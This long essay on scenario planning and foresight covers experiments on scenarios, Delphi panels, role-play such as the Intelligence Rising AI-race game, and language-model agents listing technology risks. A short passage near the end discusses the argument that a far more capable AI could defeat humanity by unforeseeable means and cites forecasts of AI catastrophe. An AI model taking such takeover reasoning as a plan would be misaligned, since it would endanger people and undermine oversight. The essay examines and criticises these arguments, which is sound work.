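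Real workshops also differ from the experiment in ways that could affect the results. The participants worked alone and online for about 20 minutes, using ready-made diagrams, on questions no more than a year ahead. They weren't specialists, and typically answered three of five comprehension questions about the house-price diagrams correctly. In a workshop, colleagues might talk someone out of a surprising estimate or encourage others to give one.

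### Can an experiment test a workshop?

Some people in the field think these differences make such experiments nearly worthless. The management theorist Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Others add that a workshop's effect comes from all its parts together, including the arguments over lunch, so testing one stage alone will miss it. The psychologist Gerard Hodgkinson once tried to persuade an audience of prominent practitioners to adopt scientific methods, and Derbyshire and colleagues report that the audience was very hostile.

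Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) answer with a comparison from medicine. A patient may recover best with both a drug and social support, but doctors still test each treatment separately, then test whether the combination works better than either alone. Derbyshire and colleagues also want experiments and case studies to support each other. In one project they describe, researchers used archives to show that successful companies tend to stick with old strategies after their industry changes. The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which only the company's past performance differed, and found that past success made people less willing to change course.

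This is a good defence of testing parts of the method, but their view of replication is less convincing. They argue that scenario exercises vary so much between groups that a repeat study should aim to support the same theory rather than reproduce the same result, and they accept that, on this view, such a study can't strictly fail to replicate. Any disappointing result could then be attributed to a different group or setting. They deny that this makes every conclusion acceptable, and point out that repeated failures have made them doubt Schoemaker's explanation. But they don't say how many failures it would take to reject a theory.

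Crawford searched for studies of biases in scenario planning and found only 16 publications, many by the same two researchers. Where the setting was clear, studies with students mostly took place in classrooms, while studies with professionals took place at work and usually lasted much longer. If professionals respond differently from students, nobody can tell from these studies whether expertise, setting or time is responsible.

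### When is a wider range a better one?

Even a perfect experiment on the width of people's ranges would not show that scenarios improve their judgement. A manager who says that between 0% and 100% of truck journeys will be driverless can't be wrong, but she has told the company nothing. One common way to score a 90% range penalises both faults:

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome misses it

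Suppose one manager gives a range of 10–25% and another gives 5–60%. If the share turns out to be 20%, the first manager's penalty is 15 and the second's is 55. If the share is 40%, the first manager misses by 15 points and has a penalty of 15 + 20 × 15 = 315, while the second's is still 55. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the wider range would have a lower average penalty only if the 40% outcome had more than about a 13% chance. Whether scenarios help therefore depends on how overconfident people were to begin with.

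The "surprising" ranges can't be scored like this because nobody attached a probability to them. If house prices had risen to £450,000, a participant who wrote £385,000 would not have been wrong. Derbyshire and colleagues did not compare the answers with what happened, although both target dates had passed years before they published. Two outcomes would have provided little evidence about calibration anyway.

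Tests of accuracy in simpler tasks have had discouraging results. In a 1987 experiment, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people sales histories along with optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but did not make the forecasts more accurate.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, found that scenarios made forecasts worse. They showed 68 business students in Turkey graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast for the following week was 125. One group saw only the graphs. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either a mild or a strong version. The students gave a forecast and said how likely it was that demand would fall within 5% of it,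 which let the researchers work out how much variation each student expected.

| Group | Average error (units) | Expected variation, steady products | Expected variation, erratic products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |

(Variation is the standard deviation in units.)

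The students who read scenarios made errors about 40% larger than the others, and expected hardly any more variation. All three groups greatly underestimated how much demand would vary, and barely noticed that demand for some products was far more erratic than for others. Goodwin and colleagues think the students who read scenarios focused on whichever one matched the latest week's demand. If demand had just risen, the hopeful scenario seemed to explain why, and the gloomy one was easy to ignore.

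This is a harsh test, because the researchers had generated the demand figures at random, so the scenarios had no bearing on them and were best ignored. A real scenario may contain something useful, such as a change in licensing rules that a manager had overlooked. The students also read short texts that someone else had written about the following week, rather than spending days building their own stories about 2045. Still, the result shows that reading two opposing stories doesn't automatically make people more open to both.

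Tetlock's exercise on the future of Canada was closer to real scenario planning, but it did not improve the experts' accuracy either. Another study found that companies using scenario planning grow faster and make more profit, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may be more likely to adopt it. None of these studies tested whether a full Intuitive Logics exercise makes people's ranges more accurate.

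The rail company could run that test on itself. It would ask its managers for 90% ranges on perhaps thirty quantities that will be known within two years, such as diesel prices, drivers' wages and the number of licensed driverless trucks. Half the managers, chosen at random, would then go through all eight stages, while the other half spent the same number of days discussing the same topics without writing scenarios. Everyone would give their ranges again, and two years later the company would add up the penalties. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of thinking about the questions for longer. Scenario planners care about much longer horizons than two years, but if the scenarios didn't improve ranges for 2028, the company would need other evidence that they improve ranges for 2045.

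## Do role-play, group exercises and AI agents bring out missing futures?

A scenario can't include a route that nobody at the workshop thought of. Bringing in more people seems an obvious remedy, and how much they help depends on how differently they think. A tax lawyer, a truck driver and a battery chemist, for example, will probably imagine different ways for the same technology to arrive.

Suppose each person has a 20% chance of thinking of a particular route. If five people think independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With twenty people it is almost 99%. Now suppose they all trained in the same field, and there is a 50% chance that nothing in that training would lead anyone to the route. If the training could lead them to it, each person has a 40% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least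 one of five finds the route falls to 46%, and adding more people cannot raise it above 50%.

### Talking together and working apart

Groups can also lose ideas their members had. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, believed people could think of about twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958, Donald Taylor and two colleagues at Yale compared groups of four with sets of four people who worked separately, merging the separate lists and counting each repeated idea once. One task, a small foresight exercise, was to list what would follow if people began to be born with an extra thumb on each hand. The merged lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups produced, and many later experiments also found that groups did worse.

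Much of the loss seems to come from having to take turns. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms and let each speak only while the others were silent. Even when they couldn't hear one another, they produced far fewer ideas than people who could speak whenever they liked. People who have to wait may forget an idea or decide it isn't worth mentioning.

Discussion also tends to favour what everyone already knows. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four chose a student president after each member had read a partly different set of facts about the candidates. Together, the members knew enough to see that one candidate was the best, but most groups chose someone else. A workshop on heating could similarly overlook an unusual system that only one member has seen working abroad.

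These experiments suggest that people should each write down their ideas alone before discussing them. Discussion may still be useful, since a group has to combine and criticise the ideas, and most of the experiments tested students on short tasks.

### Delphi

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps experts apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without repercussions. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often the median and the range of the middle half. The coordinator usually also asks people with unusual answers for their reasons and circulates those. Everyone then answers again, and the process runs for two or more rounds.

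In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, with 2 ties. This is fairly good evidence for Delphi as an estimation method. However, many of the panels were students answering general-knowledge questions, and Delphi did not consistently beat other structured methods.

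This is weaker evidence that Delphi finds missing futures, because a panel can estimate only what is on the questionnaire. RAND tried to deal with this in its 1964 forecasts, an early Delphi exercise. The first questionnaire asked experts to name inventions and breakthroughs, and later ones asked when these would arrive. An invention that nobody named at the start still had little chance of getting a date.

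The later rounds may also push out one person's unusual idea. Suppose one of fifteen experts gives a new heating method a 40% chance and the rest give it 2%. After seeing the median, that expert might drop to 5%, either because the others gave good reasons or because being so far from everyone else is uncomfortable. A coordinator who treats agreement as success would count either as progress. For foresight, it makes sense to keep the first-round lists and the reasons for outlying answers, even when the final estimates are close.

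### A game about the race to advanced AI

Role-play makes people respond to one another's decisions, so events can unfold in ways none of them planned. Intelligence Rising is a strategy game that uses role-play to explore AI futures. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described an early version after more than 30 events and called role-play a promising method based on preliminary findings. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of a later version, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

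A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represent two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years and runs as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It doesn't know what the other teams have chosen and can keep some of its own choices secret.
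3. The facilitator decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, and often rolling dice.
4. Research unlocks new products and more advanced AI, along with harms that the teams can try to reduce.

The research leads towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps to decide whether it is safe, and the odds are better if the teams have done more safety research. Several teams often deploy on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

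The facilitators repeatedly saw teams steal one another's AI secrets, companies race, and government players react to the latest harm rather than prepare for the next one. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, someone often cheated. No team about to deploy the most advanced AI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

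The game's most striking success was in anticipating the speed of AI progress. Its designers made progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to show players that it might be faster than they expected and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. By 2024, they had found the faster timetable more accurate than those estimates, so players who took it seriously would have been better prepared than people who trusted the designers' real forecasts. But the designers had written that timetable into the rules before anyone played, so players did not discover it through role-play. The designers failed to foresee how much small start-ups would contribute.

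Players often objected to a scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players may have been realistic about markets or struggled to imagine something so far from their experience, even though the East India Company offers a partial precedent. We can't tell from the game which explanation is right.

### Why 43 games are not a controlled test

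There was no comparison group that spent the same hours reading about AI or discussing it without playing. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They relied partly on memory because they filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already knew more about AI than the general public, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

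Some of the patterns come at least partly from the rules. The facilitators found that nationalising AI companies was harder in the United States than in China, but they required American teams that tried it to pass extra checks. The designers also set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Players who start in something like a race can show how one might unfold, and perhaps which agreements would break first, but not how likely a real race is.

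Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that the game could greatly change players' beliefs, because it gave them a concrete path from the present to a very different world. That may help someone who had dismissed such a world because they couldn't see how it might come about. But detailed stories can make people believe too much or too little, so a change of mind doesn't show that their judgement improved. The team planned a separate study of the game's effects on players, using surveys and interviews.

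### Role-play as a forecasting method

Better evidence on role-play comes from disputes whose outcomes researchers already know. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a story from the electricity company Contact Energy. In 1999, New Zealand's government split up a rival generating company, and Contact had its executives act as the managers of the competing firms. The behaviour that emerged was so unlike what the executives expected that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers said they later found that the exercise "had already foretold the future". If this account is accurate, the role-play did bring out a missing future.

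Green then tested the method on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. They included a dispute between artists and a government over financial support, a nurses' strike and an argument between American football players and team owners over revenue. Some people read a description and predicted the decision. Others acted out the parties' roles, and Green treated the decision they reached as the forecast. He also asked 21 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, for their predictions.

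Two other sources report similar figures. Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) covers eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) gives results for five real situations.

| Share of forecasts that were correct | Role-play | Game theorists | Unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
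| Six conflicts (2002) | 64% | 37% | 28% |
| Eight conflicts (2004) | 62% | 31% | 32% |
| Five situations | 56% | not tested | 16% |

The differences are large, but the three rows are not independent. Three of the six conflicts in the first row came from earlier research by the forecasting expert J. Scott Armstrong, and some of the same conflicts reappear in the second row. The 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study also cover only a few conflicts, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts of 158 separate conflicts would be. If the chosen conflicts happened to suit role-play, adding more participants would not correct that.

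Game theorists could object that Green tested them rather than their theory. He defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem, so a poor forecast might reflect a hasty answer. Armstrong argues in his commentary on the study, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, that the biases in the study's design favoured the game theorists. Their small lead over unaided judgement seems to have depended on a single case. *Role Play Works* reports that in the five conflicts where the parties dealt with one another, game theorists were right 28% of the time and students 27%.

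Another possible explanation for role-play's success is that each forecast involved more people. In the 2002 study, 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, or about six people per forecast, while 290 people produced 207 forecasts by unaided judgement. But Green's later research found no sign that forecasters became more accurate by working together, which makes this explanation less likely.

Just imagining oneself in a role doesn't seem to be enough. Green's *Role Thinking* describes a test in which people considered how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, without acting anything out. Their predictions were right about a third of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Apparently, a person simulating a negotiation alone leaves out something that appears when people have to answer one another. This is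 some of the best evidence that a shared exercise can correct one person's mental simulation.

It is still not evidence that role-play finds futures nobody has thought of, because Green's participants chose from a list of possible decisions that had to include the real one. The conflicts also involved a few parties facing a specific decision, while a technology may depend on thousands of laboratories and millions of customers. Truckers, insurers and ministers could usefully act out a dispute over driverless trucks, but this would not show whether the trucks' sensors work in fog.

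### Experiments in simulated futures

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose studying how people behave with technologies that don't exist yet. Experimenters would simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of it and measure what they think and do. For instance, half the participants might spend a day with a simulated home robot that reports crimes to the police, and the other half with one that never does. The researchers could then compare how freely people talk in front of each robot.

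This approach provides the comparison that Intelligence Rising lacks. It could also reveal reactions the experimenters did not expect. However, they have to think of the robot first, so the method can't uncover a technology nobody has conceived. Rahwan and colleagues accept that such experiments face serious threats to their validity. They think these threats have put scientists off, and they consider more immersive methods as a partial answer. One obvious threat is that a person who spends a day with a simulated robot has not grown up with robots and knows the experiment will end.

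The method's usefulness also depends on how developed a technology is. The nine-level readiness scale runs from level 1, where scientists have only observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the system is in full operation. According to Fröhling and colleagues, the proposal is that simulations become informative only at around level 4, roughly when the main parts work together in a laboratory.

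The restriction is sensible, because participants in a simulation of a level 2 technology may just be reacting to the experimenters' guesses. But it excludes many of the technologies that people are most likely to dismiss as unimaginable. Fröhling and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could suggest consequences for technologies below that limit.

### The Futures Wheel, round by round

They used the Futures Wheel, a method that the futurist Jerome Glenn introduced in the early 1970s. One person or a group can do it with only paper and a pen. The subject, for example "most long truck journeys are driverless", goes in the centre.

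1. In the first round, participants ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They might answer that roadside motels lose their customers.
2. In the second round, they ask the same question about each first-round answer. If the motels close, small towns may lose tax revenue.
3. In the third round, they ask it again about each second-round answer, often in a way that leads back to the subject. Towns short of money might charge driverless trucks a toll, which would slow their spread.

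If every question gets three answers, the wheel will contain 3, then 9, then 27 consequences, or 39 in all. This gets people to think beyond the first effects that come to mind. But the wheel doesn't include estimates of how likely each consequence is, and the toll can come about this way only if every earlier step in the motel story happens too.

The wheel also starts by assuming that the technology has arrived, so it can reveal consequences people have missed but not how the technology could come about. It doesn't help someone who doubts driverless trucks because they can't see how anyone would insure them. Participants would have to work backwards and ask what could have happened just before the trucks became common.

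### Six agents and 84 people

Fröhling and colleagues applied the wheel to four uses of AI at different stages of development. The most mature was a chatbot companion (level 9), followed by a soft toy that answers children's science questions (level 7) and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative (level 5). The least mature was the "Death App" (level 2), an idea for a service that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers.

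Six AI agents worked on each wheel. They were copies of the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, each told to adopt a different attitude: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks rather than benefits. The agents never saw one another's answers, so they resembled people writing separate lists more than a group in discussion.

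After the third round, the agents sorted their consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers ran the whole process 30 times for each use. Depending on the use, a run produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, which included 27 to 47 different risks.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in the same kind of wheel online, each working alone. The experts had relevant jobs. For example, teachers worked on the toy and psychologists on the griefbot. Thirty-six of the participants could ask an AI for suggestions, and the other 48 had no AI help. Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. Of these, 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the people's.

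The agents produced more systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society. On the three less mature uses, the agents' lists contained 26 to 32 risks each, while experts without AI help listed 7 to 17. Raters judged 84% to 100% of the agents' risks systemic, depending on the use. For the experts' risks, the share ranged from 12% for the griefbot to 100% for the Death App, where they had listed only seven. People with AI help listed about as many risks as the agents, but a smaller share were judged systemic.

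Some of this difference may come from wording. One layperson wrote that children could lose friends if they played with the AI toy too much, and the agents' list included "Social isolation among children is widespread". These are much the same idea at different scales. In the third round, the agents had instructions to describe effects on society, so they were bound to produce many statements about health systems, markets and courts. Their larger number of systemic risks therefore does not show that they found more routes that people had missed.

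Adding runs also brought diminishing returns, as adding people with the same training does. New risks and benefits kept appearing at first, but the total levelled off after about 20 runs. Giving the agents different attitudes changed the balance between hopes and fears, but it did not give them different knowledge. Neither the agents nor the 84 people listed any environmental risks.

In interviews, seven specialists reviewed the agents' lists for the three less mature uses and filled some of the gaps by adding 19 risks. They pointed out that mass-produced toys would create electronic waste, and that a child might tell a toy about abuse without any adult finding out. They also rejected some of the agents' risks, such as data breaches, because these apply to any AI system. But one specialist said the list included risks they had "never thought about in this way".

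### What did the raters think was likely?

The average ratings published by Fröhling and colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 5, don't support their summary's claim that raters judged the experts' risks more likely than the agents'. In the table below, the rows for people cover those who worked without AI help.

| AI use | Source of the risks | Likely | Severe | Easy to engage with | Must learn a lot first |
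|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | Agents | 3.79 | 3.69 | 3.81 | 3.60 |
| AI toy | People | 3.71 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 2.54 |
| Griefbot | Agents | 3.71 | 3.68 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Griefbot | People | 3.12 | 3.40 | 3.52 | 2.75 |
| Death App | Agents | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.50 | 3.65 |
| Death App | People | 3.81 | 3.54 | 3.96 | 2.95 |

Raters judged the agents' risks clearly more likely than people's for the griefbot, and almost equally likely for the other two uses. The averages seem to combine experts' risks with laypeople's, so experts may have scored higher than the averages in the table. The laypeople's griefbot risks included "Society could collapse" and "A lot of people could die", which probably lowered the average. Without separate figures for the two groups, the claim about experts is unsupported.

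Even if raters had clearly preferred the experts' risks, this would not show that those risks were more probable. Suppose a rater gives 2 out of 5 to the agents' warning that lawsuits over AI avatars will overload the courts. The rater may know how courts work and have good reason to doubt the warning. Or they may have failed to picture how griefbots could lead to so many lawsuits, and so concluded that it won't happen. The rating would be the same in both cases. Using experts to filter an AI's suggestions could therefore remove both nonsense and the futures that the AI was supposed to add.

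High ratings are also hard to interpret. The agents' griefbot list averaged 3.71 for likelihood, even though it included the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks governing personal identity. The raters may have found such sweeping statements convincing because they sounded like the conclusions of an expert report.

The last two columns are only loosely relevant to the simulation heuristic. Raters said they would need to learn much more before engaging with the agents' risks, but they did not think those risks less likely. If difficulty strongly lowered judged likelihood, the agents' risks should have been rated less likely. However, the raters were describing how hard a risk was to understand or use, not how hard it was to picture it happening, and different experts rated the two sets of risks.

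Only outcomes could show which list was better, and the study has no data on them. Many of the risks, such as "Social fragmentation undermines collective action", are also too vague to check. Testing the agents on an old technology would not solve the problem, because a model asked to predict the effects of smartphones from the standpoint of 2006 has been trained on text about what happened. Researchers would need to write checkable versions of both lists for a new product, store them, and count years later how many risks from each had happened.

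### Newer models and mixed teams

GPT-4.1 mini was a small, cheap model from 2025, and far stronger ones are now available. In the researchers' comparison, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run and GPT-4.1 mini produced 81, but they chose the smaller model because it was about four times faster and about 75 times cheaper. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best AI can do in late 2026. A stronger model might supply more detailed chains of cause and effect, or identify risks that are really the same. But all three models tested, including GPT-5, produced almost no environmental consequences, so a more capable model may still miss some kinds of consequences.

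Other researchers have used AI at different stages of foresight. Fröhling and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Phillip Davidson that compared human Delphi panels with simulated ones and found that AI could reproduce and extend the experts' brainstorming. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues that AI should support policymakers rather than replace their judgement. She cites research in which people's forecasts became 23% more accurate, and no less diverse, with help from a language model.

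That is encouraging, but those people were answering questions that someone else had written. AI help may have a different effect when people think of the possibilities themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were also more alike. There are hints of a similar overlap in the wheels that people filled in with AI help. An expert thinking about griefbots listed "Strain on mental health resources grows", and a layperson thinking about the Death App listed "Strain on mental health workforce grows".

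Having participants write their own lists before they see the AI's could reduce this problem, because the AI's suggestions can't steer their first ideas and the group can still use those suggestions to fill gaps. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to write their lists before or after seeing the AI's, then counting how many different routes each group finds, with differently worded versions of the same route counted once.

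## How much should failure to imagine a future lower its probability?

When people try and fail to imagine how something could happen, that is evidence that it won't happen. The evidence may be very weak, though, because they might have missed a way it could happen.

Suppose a committee of engineers thinks there is a 10% chance that old wind turbine blades can be cheaply turned into new ones. The committee looks for a method and finds none. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives its new estimate:

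P(a method exists, given that none was found) = (0.10 × m) / (0.10 × m + 0.90)

Here m is the chance that the committee would miss a method that exists. The 0.90 is the chance that no method exists, in which case the committee is bound to find nothing.

With one afternoon and no chemist, the committee might miss an existing method 80% of the time, so finding nothing lowers its estimate only from 10% to about 8%. If fifty laboratories have searched for twenty years without success, and would miss an existing method only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 1%.

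Counting cases gives the same result. If 100 of 1,000 engineering problems have a solution, the committee would miss 80 of those solutions and find nothing for the 900 unsolvable problems. Of the 980 problems it fails to solve, 80 can be solved, or about 8%. The laboratories would fail to solve 910 problems, of which only 10 can be solved, or about 1%.

This calculation assumes that nobody mistakes a bad method for a good one. But people thinking about the distant future often do, because a story can be convincing even when it describes something impossible. Suppose a group of storytellers can describe a convincing method for 90 of the 100 solvable problems, but also for 810 of the 900 unsolvable ones. Then 10 of the 100 problems it fails on are solvable, as are 90 of the 900 it has a convincing method for. Both rates are 10%, the same as for all 1,000 problems, so the group should not change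 its estimate whether or not it can tell a convincing story.

### How good was the search?

In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, the philosopher Dellsén applies the same rule to scientific theories. He asks when scientists' failure to find an equally well-supported rival to a theory is a good reason to think there isn't one. Suppose only 20% of theories of some kind have no such rival, but scientists find a rival 90% of the time when one exists. If they have found no rival to a particular theory, the probability that none exists rises from 20% to 71%, so a good search can overcome a strong initial suspicion that there is a rival.

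Dellsén suggests that four things affect how good a search is: how alien the subject is to ordinary thinking, how willing researchers are to consider alternatives, how many skilled people are looking, and how long they have had. He uses these only to compare searches, because nobody can turn them into an exact probability that a search has missed something. Even so, they are enough to distinguish some famous cases. Comte could think of no way to learn the chemistry of the stars, but hardly anyone had looked for one by 1835. Inventors have tried to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, so their failure is much stronger evidence that it can't be done.

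In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) formally model the same kind of reasoning. They argue that when clever scientists repeatedly fail to find a viable alternative to a theory, such as string theory in physics, people should expect fewer alternatives to exist. An expert who reports finding no route to a technology should therefore also report who looked, for how long and in which fields.

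### "Nobody can say how it would happen"

People who doubt a future often complain that nobody can explain how it would come about. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the event is going to happen, it will happen by some route.
2. If there were such a route, someone would probably have described it by now.
3. Nobody has described one.
4. Therefore, the event is unlikely.

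It is hard to deny that an event needs a route. But when people claim that nobody has described one, often they just haven't read the right work. Campbell, for example, dismissed flights to the Moon after others had published better rocket designs than his. The argument depends most on the claim that someone would have described a route by now if one existed, which assumes that the chance of missing it is low.

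The conclusion may not follow even if all three premises are true. If the engineers had started at 90% instead of 10%, and would miss an existing method only 10% of the time, they would still be at 47% after finding nothing.

Chess is a common counterexample. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A spectator can predict that this player will probably win without being able to predict the moves. Finding all the winning moves would take an excellent player, and most spectators would fail almost every time, so that failure should barely change their forecast.

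However, the spectator's confidence depends on the players' results in earlier games and on which game they are playing. A chess champion can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because careful play guarantees at least a draw. People worried about advanced AI sometimes use the chess example to argue that a far more capable AI would defeat humanity by means we can't foresee. For that argument to work, they also need reasons to think that such a conflict would occur and would give skill as much scope as chess does.

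The history of science gives another reason to doubt that someone would have thought of the route. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford points to the progression from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. He argues that in each period the available evidence also supported the theory that would later be accepted, but nobody had conceived of it. He infers that scientists today are probably missing good alternatives to their own theories too. He calls this inference the New Induction and the missing theories "unconceived alternatives".

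Critics object that one scientist's failure to think of an alternative doesn't mean that science as a whole has failed to think of one. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two replies to this objection and finds both inadequate. Dellsén adds that many current theories have survived longer searches by larger communities than the theories they replaced did, so past failures to think of alternatives may be a poor guide to present ones. He compares relying on those past failures to predicting rain because it rained on the last three days, even though the barometer has risen this morning.

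Stanford's argument is about theories, so applying it to technology takes some care. If engineers regularly fail to think of solutions, they probably also fail to think of obstacles. Difficulties that nobody had listed in 1967 may have held back the human hibernation that Kahn and Wiener described. Unconceived alternatives are a reason to be less certain, but they don't on their own make a new technology more likely.

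In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen criticises a different mistake, rejecting an outcome after finding a flaw in one route to it. A critic of early aviation could have correctly argued that no machine would fly like a bird, but people flew with balloons, propellers and jets instead. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, simultaneously pursued several ways of producing the material for them.

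Branwen also gives the example of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. A sceptic might list four requirements, such as dying in a hospital and the storage company's survival, and give each a 10% chance, for a combined chance of 0.01%. But these are not strict requirements, because people can be frozen after dying elsewhere and another company could take over the bodies. A better objection would be evidence that the brain loses all the important information within hours of death, because that would rule out every route to revival.

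Branwen's examples include several famous successes, and they don't show how often having many possible routes is enough to succeed. He accepts that some objections rule out a whole technology, though. A law of physics can do this, and so can a step that every version needs and nobody knows how to do. Someone who says "there must be another way" should check whether the other ways face the same obstacle.

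### Why people should still ask for a mechanism

If a missing explanation never counted against a claim, people could defend almost anything. Someone could say that telepathy will replace telephones by 2050 through some means nobody has thought of yet. Someone else could say that an unimagined obstacle will stop telephones from being replaced at all. People could defend both claims by appealing to the limits of imagination, even though the claims contradict each other.

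The probabilities of incompatible outcomes can't add up to more than 100%, so the possibility of unknown routes can't justify raising all of them. Raising one requires a reason to expect more unknown routes to that outcome than away from it. The reason might be a long trend, a record of similar successes, or many well-funded groups working on the problem. Birds gave early aviators such a reason, because they showed that something heavier than air could fly.

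The philosopher Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes a firmer line on scientific theories: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". This rule is sensible for choosing which theory to use in a laboratory today. It works less well for risks, because a city may need to pay for flood defences before anyone can say which storm will hit.

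People can also ask for too much detail. A forecaster who expects solar panels to get cheaper should be able to explain why manufacturers keep finding savings, but doesn't need to name the next ten. Requiring that list would rule out most successful trend forecasts, including the good 1967 forecasts about computers.

### The dispute about AI risk

Both attitudes to missing routes appeared in an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In this kind of project, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

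The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts in the field. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

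The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They had different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group noted that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. Like the chess argument, this is a reason to expect a particular winner without knowing how it will win. The groups also disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which is a more direct dispute about how extinction could happen.

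By Bayes' rule, the lack of a convincing route could explain only a little of this gap. To fall from 20% to 0.12% only because nobody has described such a route, someone would have to believe that searchers would miss a real one only about once in 200 times. That much confidence is hard to justify when the search covers the possible actions of machines that don't exist yet. A sceptic can still reasonably arrive at 0.12%, but most of the difference has to come from a lower starting point or from other evidence.

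The groups were much closer about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics could evidently imagine terrible outcomes from AI, but they doubted that the most extreme ones would arrive this century.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could operate dangerously on its own. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Because the Institute chose people who strongly disagreed, these figures don't represent the spread of opinion among experts in general.

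The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked a wider panel about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. These were the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly to 2030 | If AI progresses rapidly to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

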